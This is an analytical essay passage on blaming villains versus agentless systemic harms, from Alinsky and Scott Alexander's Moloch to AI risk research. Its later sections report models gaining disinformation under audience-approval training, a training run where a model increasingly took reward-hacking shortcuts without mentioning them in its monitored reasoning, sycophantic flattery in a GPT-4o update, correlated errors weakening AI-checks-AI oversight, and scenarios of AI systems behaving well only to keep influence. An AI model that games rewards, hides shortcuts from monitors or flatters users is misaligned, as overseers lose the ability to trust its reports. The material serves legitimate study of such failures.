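People can also direct their anger at the wrong targets. The Society Pages' *Who's to Blame for Climate Change?* (2025) describes a British experiment in which a video about Welsh villages threatened by the sea made people angrier and more willing to act. But people with authoritarian attitudes became more authoritarian instead, and the researchers suspect they directed their anger at people who don't conform.

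Choosing a villain may also lead campaigners to the wrong remedy. In *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* (2023), the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours nuclear power and other technological solutions, makes this case against campaigns that target Exxon. It points out that governments control 14 of the 20 largest oil and gas companies and more than half of oil production. If every private oil company went bankrupt, people would still need to heat their homes, and Saudi Arabia would still sell them the fuel. Until recently the alternatives were also very expensive. By the institute's figures, solar electricity cost about $400 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and around $70 when it was writing.

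These are good reasons not to expect too much from defeating Exxon, but they are weaker as a defence of the company. The directors and ministers who run a state oil company make choices too, though they are less sensitive to pressure from American students. Solar power became cheap partly because governments such as Germany's paid for a lot of it while it was still expensive. If the industry's lobbying delayed such policies elsewhere, it bears some responsibility for the high prices that the institute attributes to engineering. The institute agrees that companies should be punished for obstruction.

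Dislike of a villain can turn people against a useful rule. In one survey experiment, people who disliked big companies became more opposed to climate regulation after reading that big companies would cope with it more easily than small ones.

Having somebody else to blame is also a relief. Zachary Rothschild and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were quicker to find a scapegoat for environmental damage after reading that their own actions had caused it, and that guilt helped explain why. People may feel even more relief when the villain falls, but the company can carry on under a replacement. Tillerson left Exxon at the start of 2017 to become secretary of state, and Darren Woods replaced him. In 2024 Exxon completed its purchase of Pioneer, one of the biggest producers of shale oil in Texas.

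Chicago's campaigners had the same experience. Willis resigned in 1966, but the schools stayed segregated. In 1980 the federal government was still negotiating with the city over a plan to integrate them.

But Alinsky's other example, the campaign against General Motors, ended differently. The company recognised the car workers' union in February 1937, after a long sit-down strike, and from then on had to bargain over pay and conditions. Sloan, the villain of that campaign, was chairman until 1956. The strikers had wanted a contract more than they wanted him removed. Their approach was close to the rule Alinsky placed just before the one about targets, that anyone who attacks successfully must have a constructive alternative ready.

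## Naming a system as a monster: Moloch and the blind gods

Alinsky wanted campaigners to attack a person, but some writers have blamed the system itself and named it after a god or demon. The best-known example is Moloch, a Canaanite god in the Bible to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed their children. By the nineteenth century, writers were using the name for any cause that required terrible sacrifices.

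In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), an exhausted worker lets a huge machine overheat, and it explodes. The son of the city's ruler sees the machine turn into Moloch and swallow rows of workers. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*, a post about the name's history, says that Allen Ginsberg took the idea from this film for the second part of his poem "Howl" (1956), where the name occurs 39 times. Ginsberg asks what destroyed people's brains and imagination and answers that it was Moloch, which he gives a mind of "pure machinery", money for blood and armies for fingers, without explaining how it works.

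Eliezer Yudkowsky chose a different monster in his 2007 essay *An Alien God*, which compares evolution to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Before Darwin, people inferred a designer from features such as a fox's jaws and a rabbit's legs. But the fox seems designed to catch rabbits and the rabbit to escape foxes. If one designer made both, that would be like building a toaster with one part that brings electricity to the coils and another that keeps it away. Natural selection explains the conflict. Genes that help foxes catch rabbits spread among foxes, genes that help rabbits escape spread among rabbits, and nobody oversees either process.

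Yudkowsky insists that this god has no mind because he thinks amateur biologists make bad predictions by asking what a sensible designer would do. Old elephants, for example, starve when their last teeth wear out. They won't breed again, so a painless death wouldn't make their genes any less likely to spread, and a person in charge of elephants could probably be persuaded to give them one. With evolution, he writes, "There's no one to argue with." Abbott had expected people to imagine somebody in control of an emergent process, and Yudkowsky offers them a god who can't plan.

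### A thousand fish farms

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took up Ginsberg's monster in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He asked what keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it, and his answer was competition. Suppose one of several companies competing for profit finds that it can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value. Its rivals have to do the same or go out of business. Once they all have, nobody is ahead any more, and the thing they valued is gone.

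Alexander gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer and an island where rats give up art because those that only look for food outbreed the artists. He grants that competition often serves people well. A coffee plantation, for example, has to please its customers and attract workers. But if growers discover a poisonous pesticide that raises yields, and customers don't know about it, a grower who refuses to use it may go out of business.

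His clearest example comes from an older piece, *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. With all thousand farms polluting, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm has one, each earns $700 a month.

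Now take one owner who is deciding whether to run a filter, when *k* of the other farms are running without one:

With a filter: 1,000 − *k* − 300 = 700 − *k*

Without a filter: 1,000 − (*k* + 1) = 999 − *k*

The owner earns $299 more without the filter, whatever *k* is. Every other owner can do the same sum.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly earnings with a filter | Monthly earnings without one |
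|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Switching off a filter saves its owner $300 a month and costs the lake's farmers $1,000 in total, of which the owner pays only $1. The last farmer to keep a filter running would lose $299 a month while each of the others made $1.

In Alexander's story, a farmer called Steve switches off his filter first, and others copy him. By the time 400 have done so, Steve is earning less than he did when everyone had a filter, so he proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the others start to envy him. Dividing the lake into private plots doesn't help, because dirty water crosses the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who won't use a filter.

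This is a *coordination failure*, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and the outcome is bad for everyone. No farmer wants a dirty lake, so this harm is agentless too. Steve and Mike behaved selfishly, but removing them would still leave 998 farmers with the same reason to switch off their filters.

### A monster without a mind

A story with a villain explains a harm by what somebody wanted, but Alexander uses the name Moloch for a pattern of incentives. He says nobody thinks an ancient demon is behind everything. He thinks the name is useful because picturing the system as a being makes it more obvious that it isn't one. For example, a reader who imagines asking Moloch to stop will notice that there is nobody to ask.

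The name is also much easier to remember than a page of game theory, and it fills the opponent's role in a story without accusing anyone in particular. Some readers clearly understand the point. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said the essay had changed how they saw the world's problems, because so much of what is wrong "is the fault of no one".

But Alexander doesn't consistently treat the system as mindless. Later in the essay he writes that the universe's current rulers, Moloch among them, "want us dead". He has Moloch offer people power in exchange for whatever they love most, and he hopes that humanity will build a superintelligent machine that can "kill Moloch dead". He is writing for effect, but the remedy suits a monster better than a lake, where a rule requiring filters would be enough. He does discuss ordinary governments, guilds and social codes as ways out of such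 traps, but he thinks they have bad incentives of their own and technology will eventually overwhelm them. A reader who accepts this could easily conclude that no remedy short of a friendly superintelligence is worth trying.

The name can also excuse people. "Business practices are set by Moloch," Alexander writes, and "no one else has any choice in the matter". The landowners' agents in Steinbeck's novel said much the same about the bank. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, objects that the owners of sweatshops may not care much about their workers. In that case the conditions result from what the owners want, and competition is only an excuse.

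One way to tell the difference is to ask what the owners think of a rule that binds all their rivals as well. The fish farmers should be glad of one, since each would go from earning nothing to earning $700. A factory owner who says that competition prevents him from paying for fire exits, and also lobbies against a law requiring them everywhere, is harder to believe. (He could honestly fear rivals abroad whom the law wouldn't reach.)

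### Beasts, viruses and share prices

No experiment seems to have tested whether readers of the essay come away thinking of Moloch as a schemer, but there is some research on simpler metaphors. In 2007, Michael Morris and colleagues studied stock market commentary that used *agent metaphors*, in which a share index does something, such as climbing higher, or *object metaphors*, in which something happens to it, as when it drops like a stone. People who read agent metaphors were more likely to expect the day's trend to continue than people who read object metaphors or plain descriptions.

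That is reasonable to expect of a climber, who wants to reach the top, but a share index has no goal. Presumably few of these readers would have said it had one, so a metaphor may influence what people predict even if they know it is only a metaphor. Morris and colleagues also found that commentators used agent metaphors more for rising prices than for falling ones, which is an exception to the idea that people mainly see agents behind bad events.

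In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) studied how metaphors for crime affect the solutions people suggest. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. People wanted to find the source of the virus, develop a vaccine and teach better hygiene, but they wanted to hunt the beast and then kill or cage it. Other people then read about rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison, in a text that was mostly the same for everyone but described crime as a beast to some readers and a virus to others. Readers generally favoured tougher enforcement, and those who had read about a beast favoured it more. Those who had read about a virus, which people don't usually think of as a villain, were more likely to suggest social reforms.

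A later set of experiments, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found the effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. If that is right, a warning that Moloch has no mind might not fully cancel the effect of calling it a monster.

But the finding is disputed. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) reported four further experiments, which added a version of the text with no metaphor for crime. People became keener on enforcement after reading any of the versions, and the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), replicating their own result and arguing that public opinion about crime had shifted since the first studies. An effect that appears in one team's experiments and not in another's is probably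 small at best. Alexander's metaphor could have a larger effect, since he repeats it for thousands of words and these studies changed only a word or a sentence.

### Neighbours who can talk to each other

Another objection is that the name "Moloch" covers problems with little in common. The fish farmers know what is wrong and need a rule that somebody will enforce, whereas the coffee drinkers need to be told about the pesticide. Cancer cells can't agree to anything. Alexander also includes the dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both have to pay, so people can end up bidding far more than a dollar for a dollar. Nintil points out that one person explaining the rules beforehand would prevent this. Someone who gives all these problems one name still has to work out how to solve each of them.

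Nintil also thinks the essay assumes that people are completely selfish and alone. Alexander imagines a country where everyone has to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everybody hates the rules, but nobody dares to break them. Nintil replies that someone could call the rules absurd over dinner, since their family wouldn't kill them, and that the idea would then spread from friend to friend. This is rather optimistic, because real dictatorships recruit informers to prevent such conversations. But it does show how much the trap depends on ignoring the trust between family and friends.

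The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had much better evidence on this point. She spent decades studying how people share fisheries, forests and water, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Standard theory predicts that talking makes no difference in laboratory games about a shared resource, because players can break their promises without penalty. In her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reports that players who could talk took less from the common stock and earned more in total. She also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that contradict the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than the people who use them. Around Valencia in Spain, thousands of farmers have shared canals for centuries under judges they elect from among themselves.

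Besides talking, members of successful groups usually watch each other and punish cheats, often lightly at first. The fish farmers could add both monitoring and fines to their pact. If each farm has a probability *p* of being inspected in any month, and a farmer caught without a filter pays a fine *F*, cheating stops being worthwhile when *pF* is more than $299. With a one-in-ten chance of inspection, a $3,000 fine would be enough. The farmers wouldn't need a king to do this, but they would still have to persuade Mike to sign, which is the hardest part.

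Slate Star Codex answers that voluntary pacts fail in practice, and gives the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland as the most famous example. But the case is weak evidence for giving power to a king, because the Canadian government had been setting catch limits for about fifteen years when it closed the fishery in 1992. It had set them too high, partly because its scientists had overestimated the number of fish.

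In Teaching American History's *Reflections on the Commons*, an extract from her work, Ostrom says that researchers can't yet explain why some institutions work in some settings and not in others. Many of the successful communities she describes consist of people who live near each other and expect to go on doing so, which isn't true of everyone who would have to cooperate on a problem like global warming. Their success still refutes the claim that only an outside power can rescue people from a trap like the fish farmers'.

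### Language models competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) borrowed the name from Alexander for an experiment on AI. They had two language models that were small for the time, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every message. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. They used another model to check messages written before and after the training for false or harmful content.

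The most striking result came from Qwen's social media posts. After training by the second method, its posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, which El and Zou report as a 188.6 per cent increase. They had told the models to stay truthful. The falsehoods could be small, such as a post saying that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article said at least 78.

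Their summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The figures in each pair come from different training runs, so they don't describe any one model. The "gains" are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head comparisons, not extra sales or votes in a real market. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

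The harm was less consistent than the title suggests. Llama's posts also became more popular with the audience, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age and income. On average, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims rose again, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training a model to win approval can evidently make it less honest, but it doesn't always do so.

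The experiment also tests only part of Alexander's argument. It shows that a seller might be tempted to use a less honest model, much as Steve was tempted to switch off his filter. It doesn't show whether sellers all end up worse off once every one of them has done the same. The word "bargain" is a little misleading, because a bargain needs another party and nobody in the experiment wanted disinformation.

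El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's own service. OpenAI's system rejected the election task because the company didn't allow training on election content. The company had no comparable rule for sales or social media.

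## AI failures that have no villain

Some of the models in El and Zou's experiment produced more disinformation even though nobody asked for it. People who write about AI risk have usually sorted harms into two groups, and this harm fits neither very well. In *misuse*, a person uses AI to do something wrong, such as faking a politician's voice. In an *accident*, the AI system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, *structural* risk, which can arise even when nobody misuses the technology and every machine works as designed. It comes from the way a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, or the way existing incentives shape the technology.

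Their example is the railways, which on one well-known view helped cause the First World War even though the trains worked as intended. Armies relied on interlocking timetables and had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue about how much this mattered. An AI version might be software that gets very good at finding hidden missile submarines. A country afraid of losing its missiles would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself, and the fighting need not involve any AI.

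Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the categories apart by asking what would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse, it is the culprit's motives or access to the technology. For an accident, it is an engineer's skill or caution. In a structural case, changing any one person makes little difference, much as another man would have driven the tractor in Steinbeck's novel.

One event can have several kinds of cause, so the categories describe causes better than they describe events. The Uber crash in Tempe looks like an accident, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. But according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected Elaine Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive,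 who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

### Drift

Drift occurs when a system's behaviour or surroundings gradually move away from the conditions under which people judged it safe or accurate. In the simplest form, the data change after training but the model stays the same.

Suppose a hospital has a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It catches 80 per cent of patients who have sepsis and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't. On a ward where 200 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two alarms in three are right. If the hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients and only 50 in 1,000 have sepsis, the same model, with no change to its software, raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Now fewer than one in three is right, and nurses will reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

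Those numbers are invented, but something similar happened at the University of Michigan's hospital in April 2020. The hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed who its patients were, and the model was raising too many false alarms.

A system's behaviour can also change over long use or from one update to the next. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they said. The company later explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on their own. That August it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in very long conversations.

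In the third form, the model stays the same and the organisation relaxes its checks. Uber switched off its emergency brake, for example, though in a single decision rather than gradually. Some months before the crash, it had also gone from two people in each test car to one. The gradual version is the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan found behind the *Challenger* disaster.

These forms of drift can make each other worse. Suppose a model gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong, and staff check half of its decisions and catch every mistake they look at. Ten mistakes in every 1,000 decisions get through. Two years later the error rate has risen to 6 per cent, and the staff, who have rarely found anything, check only a tenth. Now 54 get through. The error rate has tripled, but uncaught mistakes have risen more than fivefold, and the staff are less likely to notice.

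### A penalty in the wrong place

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble such as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in training without doing the job properly. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google reported that a penalty for such shortcuts was misapplied during a training run, so that it also fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

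Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change.

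If the 26 per cent is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run only by the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving.

The model's silence about its shortcuts is easy to explain as a fault in the training process. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores better. Attempts that disclosed a shortcut lost points, while those that took the same shortcut without disclosing it could keep them. Over many rounds, the model disclosed its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. This could happen without anyone, including the model, wanting secrecy, just as foxes could become faster without a designer wanting them to.

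A reporter could also write that Google's AI learned to hide its cheating from the people who were trying to stop it. That version gives the model a goal (the reward), an obstacle (the penalty) and a trick for getting round it, which are nearly all the elements of a plot. Little of it is plainly false, but "hide" implies an intention that the figures can't establish. The model was still mentioning almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, which seems unlikely if it was trying to hide them. The figures don't rule out an intention either, since a model that did aim to avoid detection might produce much the same numbers.

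It hardly matters to someone monitoring the reasoning which version is true, because more than a third of the shortcuts would go unmentioned either way. The two versions suggest different remedies, though. If the model is a liar, the obvious remedy is to get rid of it, but another model trained with the same penalty would probably do the same, just as another HAL with the same orders would have endangered the next crew. Dragan and Popa instead cite the episode as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

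### Five models and one mistake

A common safeguard is to ask several models the same question, or to have one model check another's answers. How well this works depends on whether the models get the same questions wrong.

Take five models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and let the majority decide. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong together:

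10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.9%

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or four models fail. If the errors coincide completely, the five models are really one model, and the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. For a case in between, suppose that 60 per cent of the time all five share a single draw, perhaps because they learned from the same source, and otherwise they err independently:

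0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.856% ≈ 6.3%

| How the errors are related | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Shared 60 per cent of the time | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% |

Adding more models hardly helps in the middle case. The shared draws alone produce an error rate of 6 per cent, so even a thousand models couldn't get below that.

I think the last column is more worrying, because people tend to treat agreement as reassurance. When errors are independent, a wrong majority nearly always has a dissenter, and a careful operator could look into any split vote. But in the middle case, about 95 per cent of wrong majorities are unanimous.

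Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. (The 60 per cent in the calculation is a different measure, of how often all five models share a draw.) On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

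Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, for example, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between the two models.

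The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Question-writers try to make wrong options tempting, and if one is much more tempting than the rest, two people who had never met might well choose it too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure that subtracts the agreement two independent models of the same accuracy would show and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

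Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Meta model 67 per cent of the time. But when the same questions were multiple-choice, the Meta model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and it extended to similar models outside the judge's own family. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore get the most favourable reports about the mistakes the two models share.

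The models in both papers are about two years old, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The direction of the results is still unwelcome, because people are likely to rely more on AI checkers as models improve and their mistakes get harder to spot.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of the same pool. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so every firm would have had good reason to reject them. But if the models undervalue someone for a bad reason, every firm can reject that person without any firm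 having decided to shut them out of the whole market.

Correlation also had some benefits. In a fuller simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model, because the few highly rated applicants had several offers to choose from. Firms also hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, so variety is worth less if it comes from using worse models.

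### Losing control without a takeover

Some writers think failures like these could add up to a catastrophe. In *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. He rejected the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise a company's reported profits than to make it useful to anyone. Early on, the measurements are good enough, and people correct the worst mistakes. As more of society runs on systems that pursue such targets, people gradually find it harder to see what is going wrong or to do anything about it, and no single event marks the change.

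In Christiano's second, more violent picture, training can give rise to patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems. These systems might behave well for years because that is how they keep their influence. Then a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, pushes a few of them outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures disturb the others, and many fail together. This combines drift with correlated error, but the story may still have a villain. A system that behaves well only while that preserves its influence is quite close to the treacherous machine of fiction, even if nobody designed it that way and no single machine is in charge.

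*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the world even if no AI system, or group of them, tries to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions have always needed people. An economy needs workers, who then have money to spend on what they want, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it can't neglect them altogether. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't, the logic Alexander called Moloch. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. Those companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture,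 which makes the process harder to reverse.

People might stay rich throughout this, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which living standards hold up while machines make more and more of the decisions, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. Making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough, because their companies would still be competing.

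A government that doesn't need its citizens' work won't necessarily ignore them. Some governments that live on oil money treat their people badly, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison isn't exact, because Norwegians kept the vote and still had other jobs, but it suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

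*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents instead of one. That is right about how the process would begin, but it may not remain unintentional. Companies that profit from people's loss of influence could start lobbying to keep it going, which would make it a deliberate injustice in McKeown's sense.

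### Whether the failures have a goal

The villain story and some of the quieter stories assume that AI systems will consistently pursue a goal, even if it is the wrong one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' mistakes fit this assumption. Several of the researchers work at the AI company Anthropic or were on its fellowship programme.

They used a standard way of dividing up errors:

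error = bias² + variance

A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too heavy has bias, while one that gives a different reading every time has variance. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. If a scale reads 2 kilograms heavy on average and its readings have a variance of 1, the total error is 4 + 1 = 5, and variance makes up 20 per cent of it. With a variance of 16, the share is 80 per cent. Hägele and colleagues call this share *incoherence*. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have low incoherence, because it would keep making the same mistake.

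The researchers tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, giving each one to a model at least 30 times. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error was variance. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer can't be the whole explanation. On one question about being disconnected, the threat that set HAL against its crew, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

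Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer mistakes overall, so less consistent errors didn't mean worse performance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Industrial accidents can still be as serious as a reactor meltdown, but the difference affects which safeguards will work. Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change the bias. So repetition helps with random mistakes, but not with the shared ones that the five models made. It also requires being able to try again, which is often impossible after an AI agent has deleted a database or sent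 a payment.

The researchers acknowledge an important limit of their tests. They needed tasks with a known right answer, and they think the training goals for those tasks were about right. When developers train a model towards the wrong goal, the researchers expect the consistent part of the error to dominate as models become more capable. Google's misplaced penalty was a small mistake of that kind, and the share of unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled.

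## Whether rogue-AI framing draws attention away from agentless failures

*Rogue-AI framing* presents AI risk as a machine with its own aims that acts against people. A machine that turns on its makers is a better subject for a film than a misplaced penalty in a training run. If villains affect attention to AI in the way the psychology suggests, four things should follow.

1. An incident in which a machine seems to act gets more coverage than a statistical harm that does the same damage.
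2. An agentless failure, such as drift or correlated error, gets more notice once somebody names a culprit.
3. People retell faults in a process as decisions made by the AI.
4. Attention to rogue machines takes attention away from failures that have no villain.

Most of the public argument has been about the fourth prediction.

### What gets into an incident database

Much of the public record of AI harm is in databases compiled from news stories. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which by October 2025 held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

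*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harm gets into an AI incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach somebody who reports it, and the report must be picked up by the database and judged to fit. Small disadvantages at each of these six steps multiply. If one kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, 53 per cent of cases get in (0.9⁶), but with a 60 per cent chance at each step, fewer than 5 per cent do.

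They think sudden, dramatic and plainly AI-related harms to English speakers are the most likely to be noticed, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. As an example of a harm likely to be missed, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

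This supports a broad version of the first prediction, though Mengesha and colleagues reason mainly from how the databases work, since nobody has a full count of AI harms to compare them with. It doesn't show that the apparent machine actor explains the difference, because the crash is also sudden and has an identifiable victim and an official investigation.

A list of incidents can measure a statistical harm badly, because an entry about one death and an entry about thousands of conversations each add one to the total. In one example, Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three drew on wider material, including a statement from OpenAI about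 its users. The researchers estimated that the twelve entries covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases of harm, nearly all of which must come from a few entries.

Counting the news reports attached to each incident would not settle the question either. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the number of reports in the database does not accurately measure the media attention an incident received. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Earlier studies of AI news coverage also leave the question open, because they mostly mapped general themes and tone and did not deal with AI risks, according to a review in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025).

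A fair test would match incidents by damage, suddenness and type of victim, then compare coverage of those in which a machine seemed to act with coverage of the rest. Until someone does this, the specific claim about machine actors is untested.

The second prediction, about naming a culprit, is also untested for AI. Mengesha and colleagues give cases of algorithmic bias a moderate chance of getting into a database if they go to court. This fits the prediction, since a lawsuit needs a defendant, but a lawsuit also produces documents, hearings and a named victim, any of which could make a case more likely to be recorded. The television drama about the Horizon scandal is similarly hard to interpret.

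### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause training their most powerful models, partly because of the risk of losing control of them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that it was dangerous to be distracted by an imagined apocalypse while companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also thought the letter emphasised speculative dangers over real ones. For example, they were worried about people relying too much on inaccurate tools, rather than the malicious disinformation the letter cited. They came close to arguing that agentless failures deserve more attention than those with a villain.

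Two months later, many AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Narayanan and two others replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the industry leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

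A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build one, which encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that talk of AI doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

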